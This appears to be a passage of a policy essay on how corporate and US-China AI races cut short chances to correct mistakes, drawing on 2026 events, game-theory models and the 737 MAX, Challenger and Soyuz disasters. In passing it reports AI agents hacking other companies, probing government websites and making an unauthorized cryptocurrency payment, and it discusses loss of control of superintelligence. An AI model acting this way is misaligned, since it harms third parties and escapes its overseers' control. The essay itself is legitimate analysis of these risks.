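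OpenAI's two-week pause in training frontier models is probably the best evidence from these years against the view that competitors never slow down, because OpenAI wasn't comfortably ahead. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and that investors were disappointed.

But the pause was short and partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs continued and that Altman still expected to release a new model soon. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since its models had just hacked other companies and it could expect lawsuits and new regulations if they did it again. 刘 mentions suspicions that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't rule this out, although the break-in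 was real and gave OpenAI plenty to fix.

OpenAI later paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the second pause in three months. The second pause doesn't necessarily mean that the first repairs failed, because OpenAI discovered several of its incidents months after they happened. Both times, however, the company paused only after its agents had affected other people's systems. Competition didn't prevent OpenAI from fixing the problem, but it may have contributed to the weak monitoring that let the problem get that far.

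### The companies agree to slow down

A company that pauses alone may fall behind, so people at several AI companies began asking for a slowdown that would apply to all of them. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Some of their employers went further. On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company SpaceX, all endorsed it within nine hours.

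Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists the three steps in the essay:

1. AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to bring authoritarian ones into the arrangement.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They could notice problems that a company had missed or preferred to ignore, and find out sooner if it was breaking an agreement to slow down.

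However, nobody had agreed on how fast AI development should go. Such an agreement would also raise legal problems, since competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for new legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety, but a company can improve its own safety without slowing down.

The chief executives may have been frightened by what their models had done, but they also had political reasons to speak up. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about the danger to humanity, congressional elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

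Altman also said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. The delay looks like a sacrifice, but it might also have suited OpenAI, whose growth had disappointed its investors a month earlier. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes the financial pressure to compete. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and the leading developers will have to outpace their competitors to profit from it.

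### An accord without a speed limit

On September 29, seventeen days after the endorsements, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, the Accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties and doesn't address the pace of their AI development, which the chief executives had said they most wanted to change.

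The government's attitude explains the omission better than competition between these companies does, since a speed limit would have applied to all of them. President Trump had said repeatedly that he wouldn't slow AI down, and his administration didn't want to lose the US lead over China.

Audits could still help people notice faults, and they might persuade companies to work harder on safety. But without penalties, a company that found the audits too expensive could do them badly and risk only its reputation. It is also unclear whether the companies have slowed down. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 in November, about five months after Mythos 5, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have come sooner if Amodei hadn't called for slower progress.

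### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for laws requiring the leading developers to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. Under his proposal, the government could block training it considered too risky. A developer that had built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

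OpenAI's experience gives some idea of what people could do in that time. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in about five weeks after admitting its involvement, so a similar investigation would fit into the wait. But it took more than two months just to discover that a model had made an unauthorized cryptocurrency payment, so a fault like that could go unnoticed until the wait was nearly over. Nobody could complete a 12-month correction cycle in that time.

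The plan's main advantage is that it could add time when AI is most dangerous. A wait after every much stronger model would add more delay as those models came faster, whereas a fixed limit on research spending would not. In Gan's example of a race, the labs cover the second half of the takeoff in about three months. If they built three much stronger models in that time and waited after each, the waits would add six to nine months.

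A lot would depend on the definition of "much stronger". A developer might avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements, none large enough to count.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulations for its own benefit. In September, he had challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, writing that if they didn't, their call was just a bid for regulatory capture or a trick before the elections.

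A company's failure to slow down alone doesn't show that it is insincere about wanting a slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can gain from slowing down together with its rival but lose from doing so alone. Even a completely sincere company would therefore wait for a joint agreement, as would a cynical one that only wanted to burden its competitors.

Sacks's argument is stronger if the details of a law favour large companies. They can more easily afford audits and risk assessments, so applying the same requirements to everyone could drive out small competitors. A wait that applied only to the most advanced models would instead hold back the companies proposing it while others caught up.

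A company would give better evidence of sincerity by making a sacrifice whether or not its rivals did the same. Letting in outside evaluators could count, as long as they are free to publish unfavorable findings. But Mills reports doubts that some evaluators are independent enough, because they have close ties to the industry and share some of its funders.

### What state laws require of everyone

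While the companies debated a federal law, three states had already passed laws that apply to all the large developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe these requirements:

| Law | In force | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
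| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, if annual revenue is over $500 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws grew partly out of the companies' voluntary policies, as Anthropic had hoped when it published its policy in 2023. Voluntary action succeeded in that one company's precaution eventually became a requirement for its competitors. However, this took more than two years, and Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause before two of the laws took effect.

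The laws mainly help people notice and report failures. A developer must now break the law to gain an advantage over a law-abiding rival by keeping a serious incident secret. But reporting deadlines don't help with failures that nobody has discovered, and none of the requirements in the table limits how fast a company can go or forces it to stop.

The laws may also change company practices less than they seem to. OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its existing practices fit the requirements of California and the European Union, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about what OpenAI took in every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. A company would probably worry more about bad publicity or about giving its victims evidence to use in court.

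Experts nevertheless seem to think that fairly ordinary measures could reduce the danger from competition. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads to the release of unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as before. With "pragmatic mitigations", they no longer put it above 10%. The definition of catastrophe was broad enough to include $100 billion in losses, and the experts answered before the companies' failures and promises of 2026.

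## State rivalry compared with commercial competition

American AI companies compete under a government that could make the same rules for all of them. The United States and China have no authority above them, so if their rivalry leaves too few chances to correct AI mistakes, the problem could be harder to fix than it would be among companies. But governments can do things that companies can't, such as using taxes to pay for a delay.

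| | Companies | States | Step in correcting a fault that this affects most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prize for winning | Customers, profit, influence over standards | Wealth and possibly military dominance | Stopping to make a repair |
| Cost of losing | Lower sales, perhaps bankruptcy | Less influence, or in the worst case conquest | Stopping to make a repair |
| Who can impose a common rule | Their governments | Nobody | Getting everyone to adopt the repair |
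| Secrecy | Methods are secret, but customers and testers can use the products | A government can classify everything | Noticing and explaining |
| Liability | Victims can sue, and regulators can impose fines | Governments can often block lawsuits, especially by foreigners | Paying for the repair |
| Publishing failures | Some laws now require it | Mostly the government's own choice | Helping others find the same fault |

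Losing an AI race may be more survivable for a state than its leaders think. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes several experts who disagree about this. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI wouldn't let a country safely destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, because the rival could use decoys and nobody could rehearse the attack. If he is right, a nuclear power could stop to fix a dangerous system even while its rival went ahead. But Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A president who wrongly expected to lose everything would be just as unwilling to stop as one who was right.

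Secrecy probably does the most damage to noticing and explaining faults. Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. A military laboratory would be much less likely to let them in. Secrecy may also fail to keep information from the rivals it is meant to exclude. Soviet spies got key information from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, while most scientists who might have spotted its mistakes knew nothing about it.

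Governments sometimes publish their failures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a security incident report that the UK AI Security Institute released in 2026. But that institute exists to make AI safer, so its report is weak evidence that an army would publish its own failures.

### What governments can do that companies can't

A government can run a safety programme that earns no money, and it doesn't go bankrupt if its AI falls behind for a year. It can also order every developer on its territory to stop at the same time, which removes the fear that a domestic rival will take advantage of the pause.

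However, governments also face pressure from investors. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, and that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of American output the following year. A president who ordered a pause might cause a recession. Companies are already spending much more than governments usually do on such projects. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* compared five companies' yearly spending on data centres to a dozen Manhattan Projects.

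### RAND's model of two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from RAND, model two countries that each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less effort to reduce risk. The model has four quantities:

- *A* is the payoff for developing AGI first.
- *B* is the payoff for coming second.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. It is less than a half.
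- *c* is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates.

Countries that choose the same pace each win half the time. If one country stays at the baseline, the other gains by accelerating when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better if it accelerates, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, the countries are in a coordination game, where each does best to match the other's pace, like the firms in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

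With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 0.3 for *x*, the left-hand side is 16. A country that thought accelerating added a 5% chance of a catastrophe it valued at −400 would expect to lose 20 from that risk, which is more than 16. Quite modest fears could therefore be enough to get out of the prisoner's dilemma, provided both countries had them.

The two countries might still race out of mistrust. Once one accelerates, the other gains nothing by holding back, because both already face the full expected harm. That assumption is doubtful for AI, since two reckless projects are probably more dangerous than one, and Abraham and colleagues suggest changing it in future work. In the example, if the second project added more than 16 to the expected harm, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival was racing.

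A second version of the model has many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each can threaten to accelerate forever if the other ever does. Holding back is then stable if

*c* + (*C* − *D*) × *p*/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*)

Here *C* is what each country earns in a round if both hold back, *D* is what each earns if both accelerate, and *F* is what a country earns by accelerating alone. Suppose *c* is only 10, which would make a single round a prisoner's dilemma, and *C*, *D* and *F* are 5, 4 and 6. The countries can still hold back as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 62%.

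A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and to respond. Slow progress helps because it makes AGI less likely to arrive before anyone can react, but poor monitoring offsets that advantage by making each round longer. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize ways for the United States and China to verify each other's promises.

### Why winning might defeat the purpose of the race

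Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence should want to avoid the race. Those reasons are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and want above all to survive. If both are true, a state that tries to win faces three dangers:

- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. If it can steal the research instead, the leader's advantage won't last.
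- **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat every army could also defeat the state that built it, and racing leaves less time to learn how to control it.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of such a system could overpower the rest of their own country, so an American victory might not preserve American democracy.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, much like the coordination game in RAND's model. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice in every case.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

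But that figure depends on how bad it is to be the only state that holds back. If the lone racer got 8 and the other state got −20, a state would need to be more than 91% sure that its rival would also hold back. Someone who expects China to use superintelligence to dominate the world would choose numbers more like these. Katzke and Futerman argue that the risks of war and loss of control make racing alone much less attractive than that, so a state's choice depends heavily on whether its leaders believe in those dangers.

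A state might race to build superintelligence even if it could lose control of it. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, and consider the two outcomes equally bad. They will then build it. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one below 10% would reverse their decision, even if no one became less selfish.

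Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be decisive only if AI improved extremely quickly, since other states could otherwise keep up or intervene. States therefore have much less reason to race for military dominance unless they expect a fast takeoff, which makes such a race a poor substitute for one. Companies have reason to compete at any takeoff speed, because they can lose customers to a slightly better product.

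Their hopes for inspection look weaker, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, and in 2026 the leading developers are companies that also serve ordinary customers. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors could check military uses only by seeing a great many military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognizable, for example by running them on distinct hardware. Inspectors could then see more, but the agreement wouldn't slow civilian development.

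### Keeping a lead in order to spend it

The opposing argument is that a less careful developer will take the lead if careful ones slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, partly for safety, because a healthy lead would let it give up some of its advantage to, for instance, do extra alignment work at the most dangerous stage. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected to a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, arguing that a unilateral halt would give China an enormous advantage.

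Aschenbrenner's reasoning is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader takes more care when its lead is larger. But the lead helps only if it is long enough and the government is willing to use it to take more care. If the whole American lead were the 64 days that China's Moonshot needed to match one of Anthropic's scores, it would leave time for about one investigation like OpenAI's five-week inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, but far too little for a 12-month correction. The real lead may be longer, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

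A government's willingness to use its lead for safety is more doubtful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about alignment. If a government races to gain time for safety and then doesn't use it, every generation of systems arrives sooner with no gain in safety.

If the leader did stop, its rivals might not follow. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a lagging one. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the severity of the catastrophe varies. If it would be severe enough, both states prefer to pause. In one of the intermediate cases, the leader pauses out of fear while the laggard races on because it sees a chance to overtake. This supports the think tank's objection, but only for some levels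 of severity.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, which would make a joint pause more likely. Their evidence includes experts' statements and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. However, the model depends on what governments fear, and in 2026 the American government was much less worried than the public.

### Is China in the same race?

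Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that China's strategy prioritizes long-term development, while American companies pursue superintelligence. He has also written that US-associated actors constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

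The evidence from 2026 partly supports him. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October, finds neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. It also notes that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Neither that nor Moonshot's decision to weaken its model's hacking skills fits a race for survival well.

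Chinese companies clearly want to catch up. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. There is good evidence of a race between Chinese and American companies, but little public evidence that the Chinese government is rushing to superintelligence. A secret government project could exist, though its need for chips and electricity would make it hard to hide.

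If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the United States could slow its own companies at much less risk than its leaders say, because the Chinese government isn't waiting for a chance to overtake them. Some risk would remain, since Chinese companies would keep advancing for commercial reasons, and their systems could be just as misaligned as ones built for conquest.

### How each rivalry strengthens the other

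Companies have used the rivalry with China to argue against rules for themselves. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that treating AI as an arms race led American politicians to sacrifice regulation at home. In this way, rivalry between states can prevent a government from using its main advantage, the power to bind all its companies at once.

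That is roughly what happened when the companies asked for a slowdown in September 2026. On September 13, President Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said he didn't want to lose America's edge over China (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026).

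Other governments were no more willing to slow AI development. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media described the proposed slowdown as an American plan to contain China, and that European governments ruled out halting AI. Washington and Beijing each suspected that the slowdown was a trick to help the other, so at least one of them was wrong. Congress was divided, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought major legislation unlikely before a serious incident, which means relying on that incident being survivable.

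A government can also use competition between companies to weaken a safeguard. In February 2026, the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow the military to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, saying current AI wasn't reliable enough for such weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic went to court. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits.

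Anthropic kept its restrictions, so a company can resist this kind of pressure. But the government could punish it because other companies were available, and the next company may find it easier to give in. The restriction on autonomous weapons was also a way to keep a person able to notice a mistake before it killed someone.

Armies have their own reason to remove the person who checks an AI's decisions. Miles Brundage, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, expects delay to become intolerable as warfare speeds up. He describes a possible "flash war", in which two automated systems react to each other and escalate before any human leader understands what is happening. An insurer that stops reviewing claims takes longer to find its AI's mistakes, but it can usually repay the customers, whereas even an excellent investigation of a flash war would come too late to undo the damage.

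States have begun, very slowly, to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write them, and nobody has decided whether they will be binding. Rules on weapons also wouldn't limit how fast companies develop the AI used in them.

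### Which rivalry removes more corrections

So far, commercial competition has probably directly removed more chances to correct mistakes than state rivalry has. Companies build the leading systems, and they have shortened tests, neglected monitoring and weakened promises to pause. The rivalry with China does most of its harm indirectly, by discouraging the government from passing a rule that would apply to all of these companies.

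The effects of state rivalry and commercial competition are hard to separate. In the earlier illustration of a five-year takeoff, competition between companies delays the adoption of fixes and cuts the number of corrections from five to three. If a law passed at the start would prevent the delay, but fear of China stops the government from passing it, then ending either the commercial competition or the rivalry with China would restore both lost corrections. This assumes that the government would pass the law if China weren't a concern, which is far from certain, since companies would still lobby against it and a slowdown would still hurt the economy.

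Commercial competition is easier to restrain than state rivalry. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have already passed rules for the large developers, while the talks on autonomous weapons took 13 years to reach the drafting stage. A national law could go further without China's consent, for example by requiring better monitoring and faster reporting, which would only slightly reduce American companies' lead. Limits on speed would reduce it more, so they would be much easier to keep in place if China had similar ones.

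If governments took over the leading AI projects, there would be fewer investors to satisfy, but also fewer outside testers, lawsuits and published failures. A government determined to win could then make the same mistakes as a careless company, and nobody would have the authority to stop it. Nationalizing AI to end the commercial race could therefore leave people with even fewer chances to correct mistakes, unless the government first reached an agreement with its rivals.

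## Engineering disasters in which schedules cut short learning

Companies and governments competed to build dangerous machines long before AI. When those machines killed people, investigators could often read internal emails, question the engineers and find out where efforts to fix the problem had stopped. The best-documented cases therefore show how competition affects corrections in more detail than outsiders can see at most AI companies.

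### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing, Airbus's main competitor, was considering a new small aircraft for the end of the decade. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August 2011 Boeing had decided to put new engines on its old 737 instead. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. This history comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after receiving about 600,000 pages of records.

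The larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

People at Boeing noticed most parts of this fault before the aircraft carried any passengers:

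| Date | What they noticed | What Boeing did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result "catastrophic" | Recorded this in at least six internal documents, but has found no record of telling the regulator |
| 2013 | Calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training | Planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system |
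| 2015 | An engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | Kept the design |
| March 2016 | MCAS needed more power over the tail at low speeds | Approved the change without repeating the failure analysis, and had MCAS taken out of the pilots' manual |
| June 2016 | Engineers raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation | Relied on pilots to cope |

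Boeing could have used both sensors without inventing anything exotic, and it later did. Training was a bigger obstacle. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX without simulator training. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that Boeing had agreed to rebate Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if simulator training proved necessary (openparliament.ca, 2020).

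Paying that rebate on all 387 MAX aircraft in the fleet by March 2019 would have cost Boeing $387 million, about 2% of the nearly $19 billion that the crashes had cost it by January 2020. Admitting the problem would therefore have made financial sense if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by slightly more than two percentage points. This estimate leaves out any sales Boeing would have lost to Airbus.

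Rivalry with Airbus explains why Boeing chose to modify an old aircraft in a hurry, but it explains less fully why the company was reluctant to spend money on safety. Boeing could have afforded the repair, since it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019. People also disagree about how much pressure was to blame. Two senior Republicans on the same committee, quoted in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), emphasized that the regulator had followed its process and that some of the assumptions behind its decisions needed re-evaluation. An unhurried company could have made the same assumptions, though it would have had more time to test them.

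### A repair that was a month too late

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches that cut power to the part of the tail MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but didn't mention the switches. The next day a different crew, who didn't know about this remedy, took off in the same aircraft, met the same fault and crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

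In early November, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent pilots instructions that didn't mention the MCAS software. Boeing described MCAS to airlines a few days later, after many of them asked for more information. At the end of the month, Boeing representatives told American Airlines pilots that a fix might take about six weeks.

In December, FAA staff estimated that without a repair the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, assuming the fleet grew to 4,800 aircraft and lasted 30 years. The danger over a few months looked much smaller, even though the lifetime total sounds like an overwhelming reason to ground the aircraft. If every aircraft faced the same risk every year, 15 crashes meant one per 9,600 aircraft-years of service. The fleet accumulated only about 113 aircraft-years between the two crashes, so the FAA's figures implied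 roughly a 1% chance of a second crash in that time.

However, the FAA had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. Of the two crews known to have faced the fault, one had needed help from a third pilot and the other had crashed. If the FAA had assumed that half of all crews would fail, the same calculation would have given about a 45% chance of another crash. Two flights are a tiny sample, and the November instructions should have helped, but the FAA had little basis for assuming such a low failure rate. HSToday reports that a government watchdog later criticized the agency for lacking measured data on how pilots react.

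The FAA also didn't understand the system well. According to Insurance Journal (2020), FAA engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the first crash, when some of them got a full picture of it for the first time. On March 10, 2019, MCAS brought down a second plane, an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and killed 157 people. Boeing had already noticed the failure, explained much of it and begun writing new software to correct it, but it planned to finish the software by April 12, 33 days after the second crash.

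Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX aircraft between the two crashes. At an estimated profit of $12 million to $15 million each, they earned the company about $2 billion. Halting deliveries would have delayed most of that profit rather than eliminated it, although customers might have demanded compensation. The public evidence doesn't show that anyone kept the fleet flying because of competition from Airbus. By then Boeing had a production line to keep moving and a reputation to defend, and a monopolist would have had the same incentives.

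The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, Canada and the European Union had done so. Accounts of the delay differ. FLYING's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* describes officials overruling engineers who wanted an immediate grounding, whereas AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* interprets the same review as showing that officials were waiting for better data.

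The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022), investigators identified seven safety issues that contributed to the accidents, and Boeing submitted a new software design that used two flight control computers at once. The April repair might well have prevented the second crash, but dealing with the other problems took a long grounding.

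### Challenger and the damaged seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had first found gas damage to such a ring in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could kill a crew. The company ordered steel for a better joint but advised NASA the next month that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime.

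The night before the launch, engineers at the company recommended waiting for warmer weather because cold made the rings less flexible. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the recommendation. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather. Including the undamaged flights would have made the engineers' case more convincing, because the rings had shown heat damage on all three launches below 61°F (16°C) but on only four of the 21 others.

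A complete repair kept the shuttle grounded for 32 months. But NASA could have avoided the immediate danger without stopping the whole programme, by postponing that morning's launch until a warmer day.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, found that schedule pressure played a large part in the disaster. NASA had planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, but nine in 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment. Some contract workers worked 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the disaster, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen on another shuttle less than five minutes before its scheduled liftoff. Astronauts were also running out of time to train. One astronaut told the commission that somebody would soon have had to insist on delaying a launch because the crew wasn't ready.

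NASA hurried partly because it was competing with Europe's Ariane rocket for satellite launches, and partly because the United States lacked alternatives to the shuttle. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reproduces the commission's finding that the country's reliance on the shuttle had created "a relentless pressure" to fly more often. Customers with a second American launcher could have waited more easily for NASA to repair the shuttle. Reducing the number of competing AI developers, as some people propose, could therefore create another source of pressure to hurry if everyone came to depend on the one that remained.

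### Vaughan's account of normalised risk

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a rival explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that NASA gradually normalised the risk, and rejected the popular view that managers knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. The first O-ring damage surprised engineers, who studied it and concluded that the joint still had a safety margin. When damage appeared again and the shuttle came home safely, they treated it as something they understood, and after that only much worse damage seemed alarming.

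They did most of this through NASA's ordinary procedures, with measurements, reviews and signatures. By January 1986, the engineers who wanted to wait were arguing against a judgement of acceptable risk that they and their colleagues had supported for years.

The two accounts imply different remedies. If pressure kept people from acting on a danger they recognized, a slower schedule would have helped directly. If they had stopped recognizing the danger, extra time might only have reassured them with more successful flights. They would also have needed a fixed limit on damage, or outsiders who hadn't become used to it.

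NASA accepted the first damage when it was launching only a few shuttles a year, which fits Vaughan's account better. Later, engineers asked to wait for warmer weather and NASA launched anyway, which fits the commission's account better. Vaughan also thinks schedule pressure mattered, but that it had become part of how people at NASA understood normal work, so nobody had to order them to cut corners.

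NASA replaced the faulty joint but did not correct its habit of getting used to known risks. Foam from the shuttle's fuel tank repeatedly struck the spacecraft during launch, and staff came to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in *Columbia*'s wing, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing seven more astronauts.

### Soyuz 1 and the race to the Moon

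The Soviet spacecraft Soyuz 1 crashed on April 24, 1967, killing its only occupant, Vladimir Komarov. The United States had flown ten crewed Gemini missions since the last crewed Soviet flight, and both countries were trying to reach the Moon. Soviet planners wanted to impress the world by launching two Soyuz craft, docking them in orbit and moving two cosmonauts from one to the other.

Soviet space officials had good reason to know that the Soyuz spacecraft wasn't ready for Vladimir Komarov to fly. The first uncrewed test craft destroyed itself on the way down. On the second attempt, the rocket caught fire on the launch pad after an aborted launch. The third craft came back in February 1967 with a hole burned through its heat shield. Komarov launched about ten weeks later. One of his solar panels failed to open, and controllers cancelled the planned launch of a second spacecraft and brought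 him home early. His main parachute then jammed in its container, and the reserve failed to open properly.

Another uncrewed flight would have required a spacecraft and perhaps a few months. It might not have revealed the parachute fault, since the parachute had worked in February. But if planners had launched Soyuz 1 itself without a crew, they would have learned about the fault without killing anyone. After the crash, they flew no crews for 18 months and launched several uncrewed craft in the meantime.

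Some of the most familiar parts of the story are poorly supported. In one version, Yuri Gagarin and other colleagues listed 203 faults in a memo that officials suppressed, and Komarov refused to give up his seat because Gagarin, his backup, would have died instead. This comes largely from a former KGB officer's recollections, which Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony published in *Starman* (1998). The claim that American listeners heard Komarov cursing the people who had sent him up is no better supported. The historian Asif Siddiqi, whose *Challenge to Apollo* (2000) is a standard history of the Soviet programme, has disputed much of this.

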